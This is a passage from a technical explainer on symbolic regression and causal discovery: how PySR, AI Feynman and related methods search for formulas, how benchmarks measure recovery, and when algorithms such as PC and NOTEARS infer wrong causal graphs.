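A computer can store a formula as an expression tree, with operations at the branching points and variables or numbers at the ends. The tree for $m_1m_2/r^2$ has seven nodes. The top node is a division. Below it, a multiplication joins $m_1$ and $m_2$, and a power joins $r$ and 2. Changing one node gives a different formula. For example, replacing the multiplication with an addition gives $(m_1+m_2)/r^2$.

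Genetic programming keeps a population of trees and improves it through mutations, which are random changes to a tree, and crossover, which swaps branches between two trees. FunSearch uses the same kind of evolutionary search, but genetic programming usually has no language model to propose the changes.

PySR, Cranmer's free and widely used program, keeps 40 populations of 1,000 formulas each by default. It repeatedly draws 12 formulas at random from a population, usually copies the best of them, and mutates the copy. The new formula replaces the oldest one in the population instead of the worst, which helps prevent variants of an early good formula from dominating the population too soon. Formulas occasionally move between populations.

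After many mutations, PySR simplifies the formulas algebraically and tunes their constants with a standard numerical method. Tuning helps formulas with the right form but the wrong constants survive. PySR waits before simplifying because some formulas that look useless are one mutation away from a good one. For example, $x \cdot x - x \cdot x$ simplifies to 0, but changing one $x$ to $y$ turns it into $x \cdot x - x \cdot y$.

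### Choosing from the trade-off curve

PySR returns the most accurate formula it has found at each level of complexity, which by default is the number of nodes. Plotting error against complexity gives a trade-off curve, also called a Pareto front. The user can look for the point on this curve where adding a few nodes has greatly reduced the error and adding more reduces it only slightly. If the user doesn't choose a formula, PySR picks one that balances error and complexity, but how to balance them is still a judgment. A formula that is too long may fit random errors in the data, and one that is too short may leave out a small but real effect.

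The user can also change what counts as complex. Cranmer points out that the dilogarithm function may look ordinary to a particle physicist but very strange to someone who studies fluids.

Without some pressure towards short formulas, a formula found by symbolic regression may be no easier to read than a neural network. Virgolin, Alderliesten and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Model-based Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression of Small Expressions*, note that some very accurate methods produce formulas with hundreds to billions of components. Memar, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SRCO*, compared several programs on 120 physics formulas, most from Richard Feynman's lectures. PySR's answers averaged 9 nodes, while those from gplearn, an older genetic programming tool, averaged 467 and were less accurate.

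### Splitting a problem into smaller ones

*AI Feynman* (2019) describes a program of the same name that makes the search easier by looking for properties that many physics formulas share. It trains a neural network to fit the data, which lets it estimate the output at points that the data do not include. It can then use the network to test for symmetry and separability:

- **Translational symmetry:** $f(x+a,\, y+a) = f(x, y)$. Only the difference between $x$ and $y$ matters, so one variable can replace the two.
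- **Scaling symmetry:** $f(ax,\, ay) = f(x, y)$. Only the ratio matters, and again one variable can replace two.
- **Separability:** $f(x, y) = g(x)\,h(y)$, or the same with a sum. The program can look for $g$ and $h$ separately.

*A framework for learning symbolic turbulence models from indirect observation data* (2025) works through the example of heat flowing through the wall of a pipe. The formula is

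$$\frac{2\pi\kappa L(T_1 - T_2)}{\ln(r_1/r_2)}$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant for the material, $L$ is the pipe's length, $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the temperatures on the two sides of the wall, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the radii. There are five variables. Translational symmetry replaces the temperatures with their difference $T$, and scaling symmetry replaces the radii with their ratio $r$, which leaves three. Separability then splits the problem into a function of $L$ and $T$ and a function of $r$ alone. Fitting a polynomial gives the first function, $2\pi\kappa LT$. A brute-force search finds the logarithm in the second, which is much easier than searching for the whole formula at once.

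The user also learns something about the problem from each step. Even if the search never found the logarithm, the user would learn that heat flow depends on the two temperatures only through their difference. *Machine-learning hidden symmetries* (2021) describes how AI Feynman first discovered that a quantity depended on three space coordinates only through the distance $\sqrt{x^2+y^2+z^2}$, and then looked for the formula.

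These findings are only as reliable as the network, because the program tests the network's estimates rather than the physical system. A symmetry can hold within the range of the data and fail outside it. A mistaken split does more damage than a mistaken guess at a formula, because every later step builds on it.

### What NP-hardness means in practice

Virgolin and Pissis proved that symbolic regression is NP-hard, which many researchers had assumed without proof (*Symbolic Regression is NP-hard*, 2022). Song, Zhang and colleagues later gave a different proof (*Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph*, 2024). NP-hard means that a fast method for solving every case of symbolic regression would also give a fast method for every problem whose answers are quick to check. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

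Users should not expect any program to find the best formula for every dataset in a reasonable time. When PySR lists a formula as the best with nine nodes, that formula is the best of the nine-node formulas it tried.

The proofs concern the worst case, though, and the formulas scientists want are often short. *ERBench* (Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues, 2026) compared PySR with UDFS, a program that tries small formulas systematically, on 40 of the Feynman formulas. UDFS recovered all 40 from five data points per variable. PySR averaged 96.5% with the same amount of data and reached 100% with 80 points per variable. But as with programs, this kind of exhaustive search soon becomes impractical for longer formulas.

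NP-hardness has no bearing on whether the best-scoring formula is true. Even a perfect optimizer would return a wrong formula if that formula scored better on the data than the true one.

### A close fit with the wrong form

Suppose the data are values of $\sin x$ for $x$ between −0.5 and 0.5. In this range, the formula $x - x^3/6$ is within 0.0003 of $\sin x$. Researchers often measure fit with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and many count anything above 0.999 as a success. The formula's $R^2$ on these data is above 0.9999999, but at $x = 3$ it gives $3 - 27/6 = -1.5$, while $\sin 3$ is 0.14.

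PySR could avoid this mistake if sine were among its allowed operations, because the true formula, $\sin x$, is more accurate than $x - x^3/6$ and shorter, with two nodes instead of seven. If the user had left sine out, the trade-off curve would begin with $x$, which is wrong by up to 0.02, and later show a sharp drop in error at $x - x^3/6$, which would make that approximation look like the true formula.

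Some functions cannot be written as a finite combination of ordinary operations such as sines, exponentials and logarithms. Irwin, Mathiasen and Etminan (2026), in *Vitrify Exact Learning*, gave seven symbolic regression programs 1,101 values of one such function, the Fresnel integral. Every program returned a formula. Six of them matched the data to within 3.4%, but all seven were wrong by between 27% and 167% a short distance beyond the range of the data.

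Testing a formula outside the original range would expose both of these errors, but the choice of test points matters. Kahlmeyer and colleagues give the example of $x^2$ and $x^2 + \log x$. At $x = 1000$, the logarithm adds about 7 to a million, which a small measurement error would hide. At $x = 0.1$, the two formulas give 0.01 and about −2.3.

### How often programs recover the formula

To measure symbolic recovery, researchers generate data from a known formula and check whether a program can find the formula. Cranmer's test used nine historical laws, with the original measurements where they were easy to obtain and simulated noisy data otherwise. PySR found seven of the nine in all five trials. None of the six programs he tested ever found either of the other two, Planck's law of radiation and the Rydberg formula for the colors of light that hydrogen emits.

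These results slightly overstate how well the method works. Cranmer counted a success if the right formula appeared anywhere on the trade-off curve, but a user who did not know the answer would still have had to choose it. Recovering a formula that people once accepted also doesn't always mean finding a true law, since one of the seven was Bode's law for the distances of the planets, which puts Neptune about 39 times as far from the sun as the Earth is, when the real figure is about 30.

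ERBench is a harder test. It counts a true formula $f$ as recovered if the program's formula $\hat f$ satisfies

$$f(x) - \hat f(x) = c_0 \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{f(x)}{\hat f(x)} = c_1$$

for some constant $c_0$ or nonzero constant $c_1$. A program that gets the form of Newton's law right but the gravitational constant wrong would still pass. No computer program can decide in every case whether two formulas are equal, so Kahlmeyer and colleagues compare the formulas at 1,000 random points, chosen without regard to the range of the original data. When they also checked by algebra, they got the same recovery rates.

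On 1,000 secret formulas, with every program on its default settings, PySR recovered 29% and gplearn 5%. Operon (another genetic programming tool), DSR (which uses reinforcement learning) and E2E (a transformer trained in advance to write formulas from data) recovered essentially none. In a separate analysis of the Feynman formulas, PySR recovered nearly all of those with one to three operations and almost none with more than 13.

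A wrong formula could still be useful if most of its parts were right. ERBench measures this as the share of distinct sub-expressions that the reported formula and the true one have in common. PySR averaged 0.49, but that average includes the formulas it got right. If those scored 1, the incorrect ones averaged only about 0.28, not the half that Kahlmeyer and colleagues infer from the overall average. Fitting a linear formula to every problem scored 0.25, so there is little reason to trust the parts of a formula that is wrong as a whole.

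Two other studies from 2026 report both close fits and exact recoveries. Memar and colleagues used the 120 Feynman formulas and counted an $R^2$ above 0.999 as a close fit. In *MOSAIC-SR*, Zheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) compared their program with others on several older test sets. For a close fit, they required a squared error below a millionth of the data's variance.

| Test set | Program | Close fit | Exact formula |
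|---|---|---|---|
| Feynman (120 formulas) | Operon | 58.2% | 39.8% |
| Feynman (120 formulas) | PySR | 43.3% | 36.2% |
| Feynman (120 formulas) | E2E | 15.0% | 2.7% |
| Nguyen (12 formulas) | PySR | 91.7% | 8.3% |
| Nguyen (12 formulas) | MOSAIC-SR | 91.7% | 75.0% |
| Strogatz (14 formulas) | PySR | 71.4% | 42.9% |
| Strogatz (14 formulas) | MOSAIC-SR | 71.4% | 64.3% |

On the Nguyen set, PySR and MOSAIC-SR fit 11 of the 12 formulas equally well, but PySR recovered one and MOSAIC-SR recovered nine. Fit alone gave no reason to prefer either program. MOSAIC-SR uses a transformer to propose 48 rough sketches of a formula, turns the most promising into 24 complete formulas, and tries 300 small changes to each. When several formulas fit almost perfectly, it chooses the one with the fewest operations. Zheng and colleagues credit the combination of learned sketches and later changes, though the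 preference for simplicity may also help.

Recovery rates depend heavily on how researchers run the programs. Memar and colleagues gave Operon three seconds and only the four operations of arithmetic, and it recovered 39.8% of the Feynman formulas. Zheng and colleagues allowed up to an hour with Operon's recommended settings, and it recovered about 5% of what appear to be the same 120 formulas. Differences in how the studies check for algebraic equality may explain some of the gap. A single recovery rate is therefore weak evidence of how a program will do on someone else's data.

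### Programs that sometimes return nothing

Irwin and colleagues' program, Vitrify Exact Learning, does not search through expression trees. It looks for a differential equation that the data satisfy, replaces the equation's approximate coefficients with exact numbers, tests the equation on data that it set aside, and then tries to solve it. For the Fresnel integral $C(x)$ it found

$$x\,C'''(x) - C''(x) + \pi^2x^3\,C'(x) = 0$$

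and from this it correctly identified the function.

The researchers count a formula as recovered if its values very closely match the true ones, both inside the range of the data and some distance beyond it. This is stricter than an ordinary test of fit, but it does not compare the formulas themselves. By this measure, their program recovered 108 of the 120 Feynman formulas, and the next best program recovered 69. On SRBench, a benchmark that does compare formulas, their program solved 74.1% of the Feynman problems, compared with a best published rate of 55.8%.

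Both kinds of test can give wrong results. In the SRBench comparison, the program's answers were numerically correct to about nine digits for 90.8% of the problems, but the checking software could not always simplify them to the expected form. The numerical test, in turn, passed some formulas that were wrong. On a new set of advanced mathematical functions, programs limited to ordinary operations sometimes passed with approximations that held over the whole tested range.

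The most useful result for oversight may be how often each program returned a wrong answer. On 389 noise-free datasets with one variable, PySR always returned a formula. Of these, 239 passed the numerical test, and another 42 fit the data but failed outside the data's range. Vitrify Exact Learning returned 371 formulas, all of which passed, and gave no answer for the other 18. When a program gives no answer, the user can collect more data or try another method, but a wrong formula that fits the data gives no warning. In at least one other case, however, Vitrify Exact Learning labeled an incorrect equation as verified.

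### Noise, narrow ranges and familiar formulas

Most of these high scores come from data with no measurement error. When SRBench adds random errors of about 0.1% to the data, Vitrify Exact Learning's rate falls from 74.1% to 0.9%. It also returned nothing for 25 sets of real observations, and Irwin and colleagues say ordinary symbolic regression is still better for such data.

Noise can also widen the gap between fit and recovery. In the published SRBench results that Memar and colleagues cite, AI Feynman closely fits 79% of the Feynman problems without noise and 73% with 1% noise. Its rate of exact recovery, as Irwin and colleagues report it, falls from 55.8% to 13.0%. At 10% noise, it closely fits 12% of the problems and exactly recovers 0.7%. Operon still closely fits 76% at 10% noise, down from 85% without noise.

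A narrow range of data makes it easier for a wrong formula to fit. In one of Memar and colleagues' examples, the true formula gives the energy of light after it bounces off an electron, but PySR returned the light's energy before the bounce. This is nearly right for low-energy light, but it leaves out the change in energy that the formula is meant to describe. Some newer benchmarks therefore use realistic physical ranges that cover several orders of magnitude.

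Irrelevant variables also make the right formula harder to find. When the benchmark's designers added one to three meaningless columns to the easier Feynman problems, PySR's exact recovery fell from 60% to 20%. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, MOSAIC-SR's fell only from 84.7% to 74.0%. Scientists rarely know in advance which of their measurements matter, so the rates with irrelevant variables included are probably more realistic.

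The Feynman formulas are also in textbooks and on public websites. A system that uses a language model may reproduce Newton's law because the model has seen the law many times, and developers can tune any program to do well on a public test. ERBench keeps its test formulas secret, shuffles the problems and variables for each user, and releases only overall scores, which makes memorization much less likely. But its formulas were generated by a computer, so PySR's 29% may not predict how well it would do on the laws scientists look for. Programs trained in advance can also do poorly on data unlike their training data. Kahlmeyer and colleagues found that three of them became much worse at recovering even $x^2$ when the inputs moved away from the training range.

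### Testing a network for Newton's law

Researchers can also fit a formula to a neural network's predictions, as a post-hoc explanation of the network. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) used this method to test whether a transformer that predicts orbits had learned Newton's law of gravitation.

They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained the transformer to predict where the sun and planets would be next. On new solar systems, its $R^2$ was above 0.9999. It could have achieved this with Newton's law, or with patterns like Kepler's, which describe the shapes of orbits without referring to force.

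To tell these apart, Vafa and colleagues trained the network further to predict the strength of the force between a planet and its sun. They then gave PySR the network's predictions along with the true masses and distances. If the predictions followed Newton's law, PySR should have found

$$F \propto \frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

Instead, PySR found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not depend on distance. For comparison, the researchers trained a simple predictor that received the true masses, positions and velocities. PySR recovered the correct law from this predictor's outputs in all five samples, so the method works when the predictions follow the law.

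The comparison was not entirely fair, because the transformer had to work out the masses from the motion, and a small planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two correct force values from each test system in the training data. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose masses are much easier to work out from their motion. PySR then found $F \propto m_1/e^r$, which is simpler but still wrong.

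The experiment is good evidence that the network's force predictions did not follow Newton's law, but it is not evidence that the network calculates the cosine of a cosine. As with the Fresnel integral, PySR had to return some formula, and the strange formulas may be rough approximations to errors that have no short description. Vafa and colleagues write only that the network behaves "as if" it constructs a different law for each sample.

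Vafa and colleagues chose to test the network's outputs after additional training because information inside a network may not affect how it handles a new task. The network could still contain information about forces that this training did not use, though *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) describes the result as a failure of gravitational forces to emerge in the network's internal representations. If PySR had found Newton's law, that would have shown that the law fit the network's predictions over the tested range, but not how the network produced them.

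The researchers also knew the correct formula in advance. Someone checking a network that models a less familiar system would not have one to compare against. They could still repeat the fit on several samples, as Vafa and colleagues did, and treat five different formulas as a reason not to rely on any of them.

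## How is a causal graph inferred from data, and when is it wrong?

A formula can predict one variable from another without showing which of them is the cause. Ohm's law, for example, gives the voltage across a wire from the current, or the current from the voltage. In a causal graph, an arrow from X to Y means that X has a direct effect on Y, so changing X would change Y even if every other variable in the graph were held fixed. Most methods allow only graphs without cycles, so following the arrows never leads from a variable back to itself.

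The search for such a graph is called causal discovery. The data usually come from watching a system without changing it, which limits what even a perfect optimizer could find.

### Graphs that fit the same data equally well

Two variables are independent if knowing one does not help to predict the other. X and Z are conditionally independent given Y if X is no further help in predicting Z once someone knows Y:

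$$P(Z \mid X, Y) = P(Z \mid Y)$$

Suppose rain (X) wets a road (Y) and the wet road makes cars skid (Z). Cars skid more on rainy days. But if rain causes skids only by wetting the road, a driver who already knows the road is wet learns nothing more about the risk of skidding from hearing that it rained.

The same pattern appears if both arrows run the other way, or if Y is a common cause of X and Z. The pattern changes if Y is a collider, a variable with arrows coming in from both X and Z. For example, a car starts only if it has fuel and a charged battery. Fuel and charge are normally unrelated, but if a car with a full tank won't start, its battery is probably flat.

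| Graph | X and Z | X and Z, given Y |
|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | dependent | independent |
| X ← Y ← Z | dependent | independent |
| X ← Y → Z | dependent | independent |
| X → Y ← Z | independent | dependent |

No set of independence tests can distinguish among the two chains and the fork (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, 2026). Graphs that can't be distinguished this way are called Markov equivalent. Two graphs are equivalent if they join the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes are not joined. A method that relies on independence alone should therefore return every graph in the equivalent set. It can do this in one diagram, with arrows where all the graphs agree on direction and plain lines where they don't.

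### Three ways to search

The PC algorithm takes its name from the first names of its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. With data from the chain X → Y → Z, it works as follows:

1. It draws a line between every pair of variables.
2. It tests each pair for independence. All three pairs are dependent, so every line stays.
3. It tests the pairs again, this time given the remaining variable. X and Z are independent given Y, so it removes the line between them and records that Y separated them.
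4. It looks at the remaining lines, X – Y – Z. Because Y separated X and Z, Y cannot be a collider, and PC leaves both lines without arrowheads.

If the data came from a collider, PC would remove the line between X and Z in step 2, before using Y, and would then draw X → Y ← Z. In larger graphs, it also adds an arrowhead wherever the opposite direction would create a cycle or a new collider. Averin and colleagues value the method's transparency because a user can trace each missing line to a particular test. A log of the tests is an accurate record of the search even when the graph misrepresents the problem.

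Greedy equivalence search, or GES, scores whole graphs instead. A common score rewards a close fit to the data and subtracts a penalty for each extra parameter. GES starts with no arrows and repeatedly makes the addition that most improves the score. When no addition helps, it removes arrows in the same way. It can get stuck at a graph that no single change improves. As with long programs, exhaustive search is impractical, because the number of possible graphs grows from 25 for three variables to about $4 \times 10^{18}$ for ten. Exact methods avoid scoring every graph separately, but *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald, 2026) puts their limit at about 30 variables.

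NOTEARS replaces these separate steps with continuous optimization. It stores the strength of every possible arrow in a matrix $W$ and minimizes

$$\frac{1}{n}\lVert \mathbf{X} - \mathbf{X}W \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \operatorname{tr}\left(e^{W \circ W}\right) - d = 0$$

where $\mathbf{X}$ holds $n$ observations of $d$ variables. The left side is the error in predicting each variable from its supposed causes. The right side uses the squared strengths, and it holds only if the graph has no cycles. NOTEARS can therefore adjust all the arrows at once by following gradients, much as in training a neural network, and afterwards it deletes the weak ones.

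### What has to be true for the graph to be right

The PC algorithm is proven to find the correct set of graphs if there are no hidden common causes, every independence test gives the right answer, and the data satisfy the causal faithfulness assumption.

A hidden common cause makes two variables move together although neither affects the other. Hot weather increases both electricity use and drownings, so PC would draw a line between them if nobody had recorded the temperature. A related algorithm, FCI, allows for hidden common causes but needs many more tests than PC. It can mark a pair as sharing a hidden cause, or put a circle at the end of a line when the data don't determine whether that end should have an arrowhead.

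The tests themselves can fail if there is too little data. For variables with bell-shaped distributions and straight-line relationships, the most common test computes

$$\sqrt{n - |S| - 3}\;\left|\operatorname{arctanh}(\hat\rho)\right|$$

where $\hat\rho$ is the correlation that remains after accounting for a set $S$ of other variables. At the usual 5% threshold, the test treats the pair as dependent if this number exceeds 1.96. Faltenbacher, Wahl and colleagues (2025), in *How PC-based Methods Err*, describe a chain in which $Y = 0.2X$ plus noise and $Z = 0.2Y$ plus noise. The correlation between X and Z is only 0.04. With 1,000 observations the formula gives about 1.2 on average, so the test usually misses the connection. PC then removes the line between X and Z too early, takes Y for a collider, and reverses the arrow from Y to Z. Faltenbacher and colleagues write that this happens in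 most simulations even with 10,000 observations, though the formula suggests that a sample of that size should usually be enough.

### When two effects cancel

The causal faithfulness assumption is that independences in the data come from missing causal links and not from effects that cancel. Averin and colleagues give a general recipe for breaking it, and one version is

$$Y = 2X + \epsilon_Y, \qquad Z = 3Y - 6X + \epsilon_Z$$

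where $\epsilon_Y$ and $\epsilon_Z$ are noise unrelated to X. X raises Z by way of Y and lowers it directly. Substituting for Y gives

$$Z = 3(2X + \epsilon_Y) - 6X + \epsilon_Z = 3\epsilon_Y + \epsilon_Z$$

so X and Z are uncorrelated, although X affects Z in two ways. PC removes the line between them without using Y and returns X → Y ← Z. This graph leaves out the direct effect of X on Z and has Z causing Y when Y causes Z. Anyone who relied on it might try to control Y by changing Z, which would have no effect. Collecting more data would not help either, since the false graph implies exactly the independences that the data contain.

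With limited data, near cancellation causes the same error as exact cancellation. The usual defense of the assumption, that exact cancellation has probability zero if the coefficients vary freely, doesn't cover this case. If the coefficient were −5.9 instead of −6, the correlation between X and Z would be 0.03, and with 1,000 observations the standard test would fail to detect it about five times in six. Kugler and colleagues cite a proof that the share of models this close to cancellation can be surprisingly large and grows quickly with the number of variables and arrows. Some systems also cancel effects by design. A good thermostat keeps a house equally warm on cold and mild days, so outdoor and indoor temperatures can look unrelated.

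Some of these errors produce a graph that contradicts the test results. In another example from Faltenbacher and colleagues, A affects D both directly and through B and C, and the two effects cancel. PC returns the line A – B – C – D, which implies that A and D are dependent, even though they had tested as independent. The researchers use such contradictions to compute a score, which requires no further tests or knowledge of the true graph. A bad score is a useful warning, but a good one is weaker evidence that the graph is correct, because the score would not detect the false collider in either three-variable example.

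### How simulated benchmarks gave away the answer

Researchers rarely know the true causal graph of a real system, so they mostly test their methods on simulated data. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) found that in the usual simulations, variance tends to increase from cause to effect, which reveals the causal order. This happens because each variable inherits variation from its causes and adds noise of its own.

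Take a chain with a strength of 1.5 on each arrow and noise of variance 1. The variances are

$$1, \qquad 1.5^2 \times 1 + 1 = 3.25, \qquad 1.5^2 \times 3.25 + 1 \approx 8.31$$

NOTEARS benefits from this pattern because it minimizes squared error. For the first two variables, the correct arrow leaves a total error of 2 and the reverse arrow leaves about 3.56. But which arrow leaves less error depends on the units. If someone recorded the first variable in units a tenth the size, its variance would be 100. The total error would then be 101 for the correct arrow and about 34 for the reverse, so NOTEARS would choose the wrong direction.

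Reisach and colleagues measured how well variance reveals causal order by calculating the share of directed paths that lead from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance. This share averaged above 0.94 in their simulations, where chance would give 0.5. They then wrote a deliberately simple method that sorts the variables by variance and predicts each one from those before it, and it matched NOTEARS and a similar program, GOLEM. When they rescaled every variable to the same variance, NOTEARS did far worse. The share was only 0.57 on real measurements of proteins in cells, so high scores on the simulations were weak evidence of performance on such data.

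Rescaling finished data removes only part of the leak. In the chain above, the correlation is 0.83 between the first two variables and 0.94 between the last two, whatever the units. Because correlations tend to grow along the chain, they still give a clue to its direction. A related clue, called $R^2$-sortability, is how much of a variable's variation the other variables explain.

Benchmark designers have therefore changed how they generate data. *Standardizing Structural Causal Models* (2024) rescales each variable during the simulation, before generating the variables it affects. According to *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation* (2025), this completely removes the pattern in the variances, but in graphs with many arrows $R^2$ still tends to fall along the causal order. Some other fixes reversed the original pattern, and a method could exploit the reversed pattern just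 as easily.

### Results from 2026

*CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 methods on 1,200 simulated systems. Of these systems, 1,000 were abstract, 100 imitated processes such as hospital care or city transport, and 100 used equations from science and engineering. Every method received rescaled data, so none could order the variables simply by their variance. One of the 18 methods was a control that puts the variables in random order and predicts each from the earlier ones.

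The main score, F1, is high only if a method finds most of the true arrows and draws few false ones. A perfect graph scores 1. The researchers also counted how many arrows someone would have to add, delete or reverse to correct the graph. The table shows how some of the methods scored without data from interventions. GIES is a version of GES that can also use such data. LiNGAM uses noise that is not bell-shaped to infer which way the arrows point. TabCausal and FoundCause are neural networks trained in advance on simulated systems.

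| Method | F1, abstract | F1, processes | F1, equations | Average corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 140 |
| NOTEARS | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 59 |
| LiNGAM | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 61 |
| PC | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 60 |
| GIES | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 65 |
| TabCausal | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 53 |
| FoundCause | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 47 |

Thirteen of the 17 real methods had a higher average F1 than the random-order control. The exceptions were NOTEARS, LiNGAM, DAGMA (which resembles NOTEARS) and DAS. All 17 needed fewer corrections than the control, but the control is easy to beat on this measure because it draws far too many arrows. The simulated processes have between 25 and 67 true arrows each, so a graph with no arrows would need only 25 to 67 corrections. NOTEARS averaged 38 corrections.

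In a separate test with 30 variables, most of the improvement from more data came between 100 and 1,000 observations, with little after 2,000. FoundCause's score rose from 0.64 at 1,000 observations to 0.66 at 10,000.

The ranking also changed on 13 real datasets with published graphs. FoundCause fell to 0.21, while another pretrained network, CDFM, led with 0.39. Li and colleagues warn that pretrained networks may do well on simulated systems because those systems resemble the training data. The published graphs come from experts or experiments and may contain errors, which could explain part of the low scores.

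*FoundCause* (Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026), written by the model's developers, reports better results. The model averaged an F1 of 0.531 on 14 real or partly simulated datasets, compared with 0.516 for the best older method, a score-based search called GRaSP, and about 0.45 for PC. FoundCause had the highest F1 on only three of the 14 datasets. Its score rose to 0.709 when the researchers ignored the direction of the arrows, so many of its mistakes were about which variable was the cause. Differences in the datasets, which only partly overlap with those of Li and colleagues, and in how the two teams may have run the model could explain some of the gap between 0.531 and 0.21.

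On 102 real pairs of variables with a known cause, FoundCause identified the correct causal direction for 76.5%. This fell to 68.4% when the researchers gave less weight to pairs from the same source. Hidden common causes were much harder to detect. When Blöbaum and colleagues hid 15% of the variables at random, FoundCause's F1 score for finding the affected pairs was 0.087, and FCI's was 0.064.

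### Measuring the assumptions on company data

These scores show that methods fail, but not which assumption is responsible. Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data*, tried to find out by following 2,901 US companies over 31 quarters. They recorded 71 types of corporate action, such as personnel changes, and 11 items from financial statements. Three annotators judged which actions directly affect which items, without seeing the data. They labeled 222 action-item pairs direct and 429 not direct, and the researchers left out the other 130 as uncertain.

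Several properties of the data make causal discovery difficult:

- **Extreme values:** even after the researchers capped the most extreme values, the top 1% of rows still accounted for 27% to 76% of each item's sum of squares.
- **Persistence:** five of the 11 items were hard to distinguish from random walks, in which each value is the previous one plus a random step.
- **Rare actions:** 40 of the 71 actions happened too seldom for a reliable test to detect an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation.
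- **Bundled actions:** the typical action shared its quarter with another action by the same company 89% of the time, which makes their effects hard to separate.

The researchers scored each method by how often it ranked a direct pair above one that was not direct, with 0.5 normally being chance. When they compared pairs that involved the same action, six discovery methods scored between 0.528 and 0.700, while a plain correlation between each action and later changes in each item scored 0.824. But some items are affected by more actions than others, and a ranking based on that alone, with no company data, scored 0.860. When they compared only pairs with the same item, correlation scored 0.643 and the best discovery method 0.579, a gap within the margin of error. The discovery methods therefore offered no advantage over correlation, even though the researchers had tuned them on the correct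 labels.

Jonnalagedda and colleagues also tested whether the search was to blame. For items such as income and cash flow, they controlled directly for the other causes in the experts' graph. If the graph and the assumptions were right, indirect associations should have disappeared and direct ones remained. Instead, the score fell from 0.647 to 0.533 on the unscaled figures, and 64% to 83% of the indirect associations found earlier remained across four versions of the analysis, so a better search would not fix the problem. The experts' graph might lack some causes, hidden factors might affect several variables, or the tests might be unsuitable. The study cannot separate these explanations, and Jonnalagedda and colleagues say that observational data generally cannot confirm faithfulness or rule out hidden causes. The labels are also uncertain, since all three annotators agreed on only 95 of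 the 222 direct pairs.

### The case for explicit standards

Kugler and colleagues argue that the field has plenty of methods but no shared epistemic standards, meaning rules for deciding which assumptions are reasonable or what can be concluded from a good benchmark score. For example, researchers treat faithfulness as basic but rarely discuss a similar assumption about correlations that is just as hard to test and neither stronger nor weaker. They also treat growing variances as a flaw to remove from benchmarks, although some evidence suggests that real data can have the same pattern.

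In one experiment, Kugler and colleagues showed that the type of graph used in a benchmark can determine which method does better. They compared LiNGAM with FLOP, a score-based search that aims only to find a set of equivalent graphs, and picked one graph from FLOP's set at random. On random graphs with 50 variables, FLOP still beat a version of LiNGAM whose assumptions the data satisfied, because the sets were small and a random choice got most arrows right. On chains of 50 variables without colliders, where each set has 50 members, LiNGAM won.

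They recommend that researchers state when a method should fail, then vary the data gradually until it does. They also suspect that no benchmark can be neutral, because removing one helpful pattern favors some other method. Their experiments support this conjecture but don't prove it. Testing methods until they fail would not settle which assumptions hold for a given dataset, but it would give users something to compare with their own data. The company study partly does this with a checklist of properties to measure before running any method.

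### What interventions add

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, which cuts it off from its usual causes. Interventions can distinguish between graphs that observation alone cannot. If changing Y in the rain example affects only Z, the graph is X → Y → Z. If it affects only X, the arrows run the other way, and if it affects both, Y is their common cause. In the cancellation example, changing Z would not affect Y, which would show that the arrow between them had been reversed.

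The benefit of interventional data depends on the method and the number of interventions. Li and colleagues replaced 200 of 1,000 ordinary observations with data from interventions. On the systems based on scientific equations, this raised F1 from 0.47 to 0.53 for TabCausal and from 0.47 to 0.52 for GIES. It lowered F1 from 0.21 to 0.16 for IGSP, another graph search, which is known to struggle when each intervention has few samples.

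Breakdowns can serve as unplanned interventions. *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events* (Orchard, Faller and Janzing, 2026) presents tests that can reject a proposed graph from one unusual event. The tests rely on the principle that weak outliers rarely cause strong ones. Suppose a database fails, and in the proposed graph a website's response time depends only on a cache. If the cache's behavior was a one-in-ten event and the website's delay was a one-in-100,000 event, the cache's ordinary effect would typically produce such a delay with a probability of at most about 1 in 10,000, which is strong evidence against the graph. The tests require knowing what failed first, or at least how many things could have. They also miss errors that do not affect how the failure spreads, so a graph that passes may still be wrong.

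### Reporting more than one graph

A method that returns a set of equivalent graphs shows where the data do not determine the causal structure. An overseer can check whether a planned action would work under every graph in the set, and ask for an experiment if it would not.

Other methods, such as FoundCause, give each arrow a probability. FoundCause also gives a probability that two variables share a hidden cause. Its probabilities depend on the simulated systems it was trained on, so 0.9 means a 90% chance only if the new system resembles them. Separate probabilities for each arrow also lose information about which arrows occur together. If the two chains and the fork are equally likely, X → Y has a probability of one third, and so does Z → Y. Multiplying them would suggest a one-in-nine chance of both, but no graph in the set contains both. Methods that sample whole graphs avoid this problem.

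Both kinds of report can still be wrong when an assumption is false. In the cancellation example, no other graph is equivalent to the false collider, so PC's set contains only that graph and every arrow looks certain. FCI would allow for a hidden common cause of Y and Z, but it would still wrongly rule out that Y causes Z.

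## How do optimizers learn which variables belong together, and does it pay?

A linkage map shows which variables in an optimizer's scoring problem depend on one another for their best values. It describes only that problem, whereas a causal graph describes the world. Finding these links is called linkage learning. Researchers mostly study it on artificial problems whose links they chose themselves, so they can measure how much of the map is right and how much it speeds up optimization.

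### A problem designed to mislead

The usual test is the trap function. In its five-bit version, a candidate is a string of five zeros and ones with $u$ ones, and its score is

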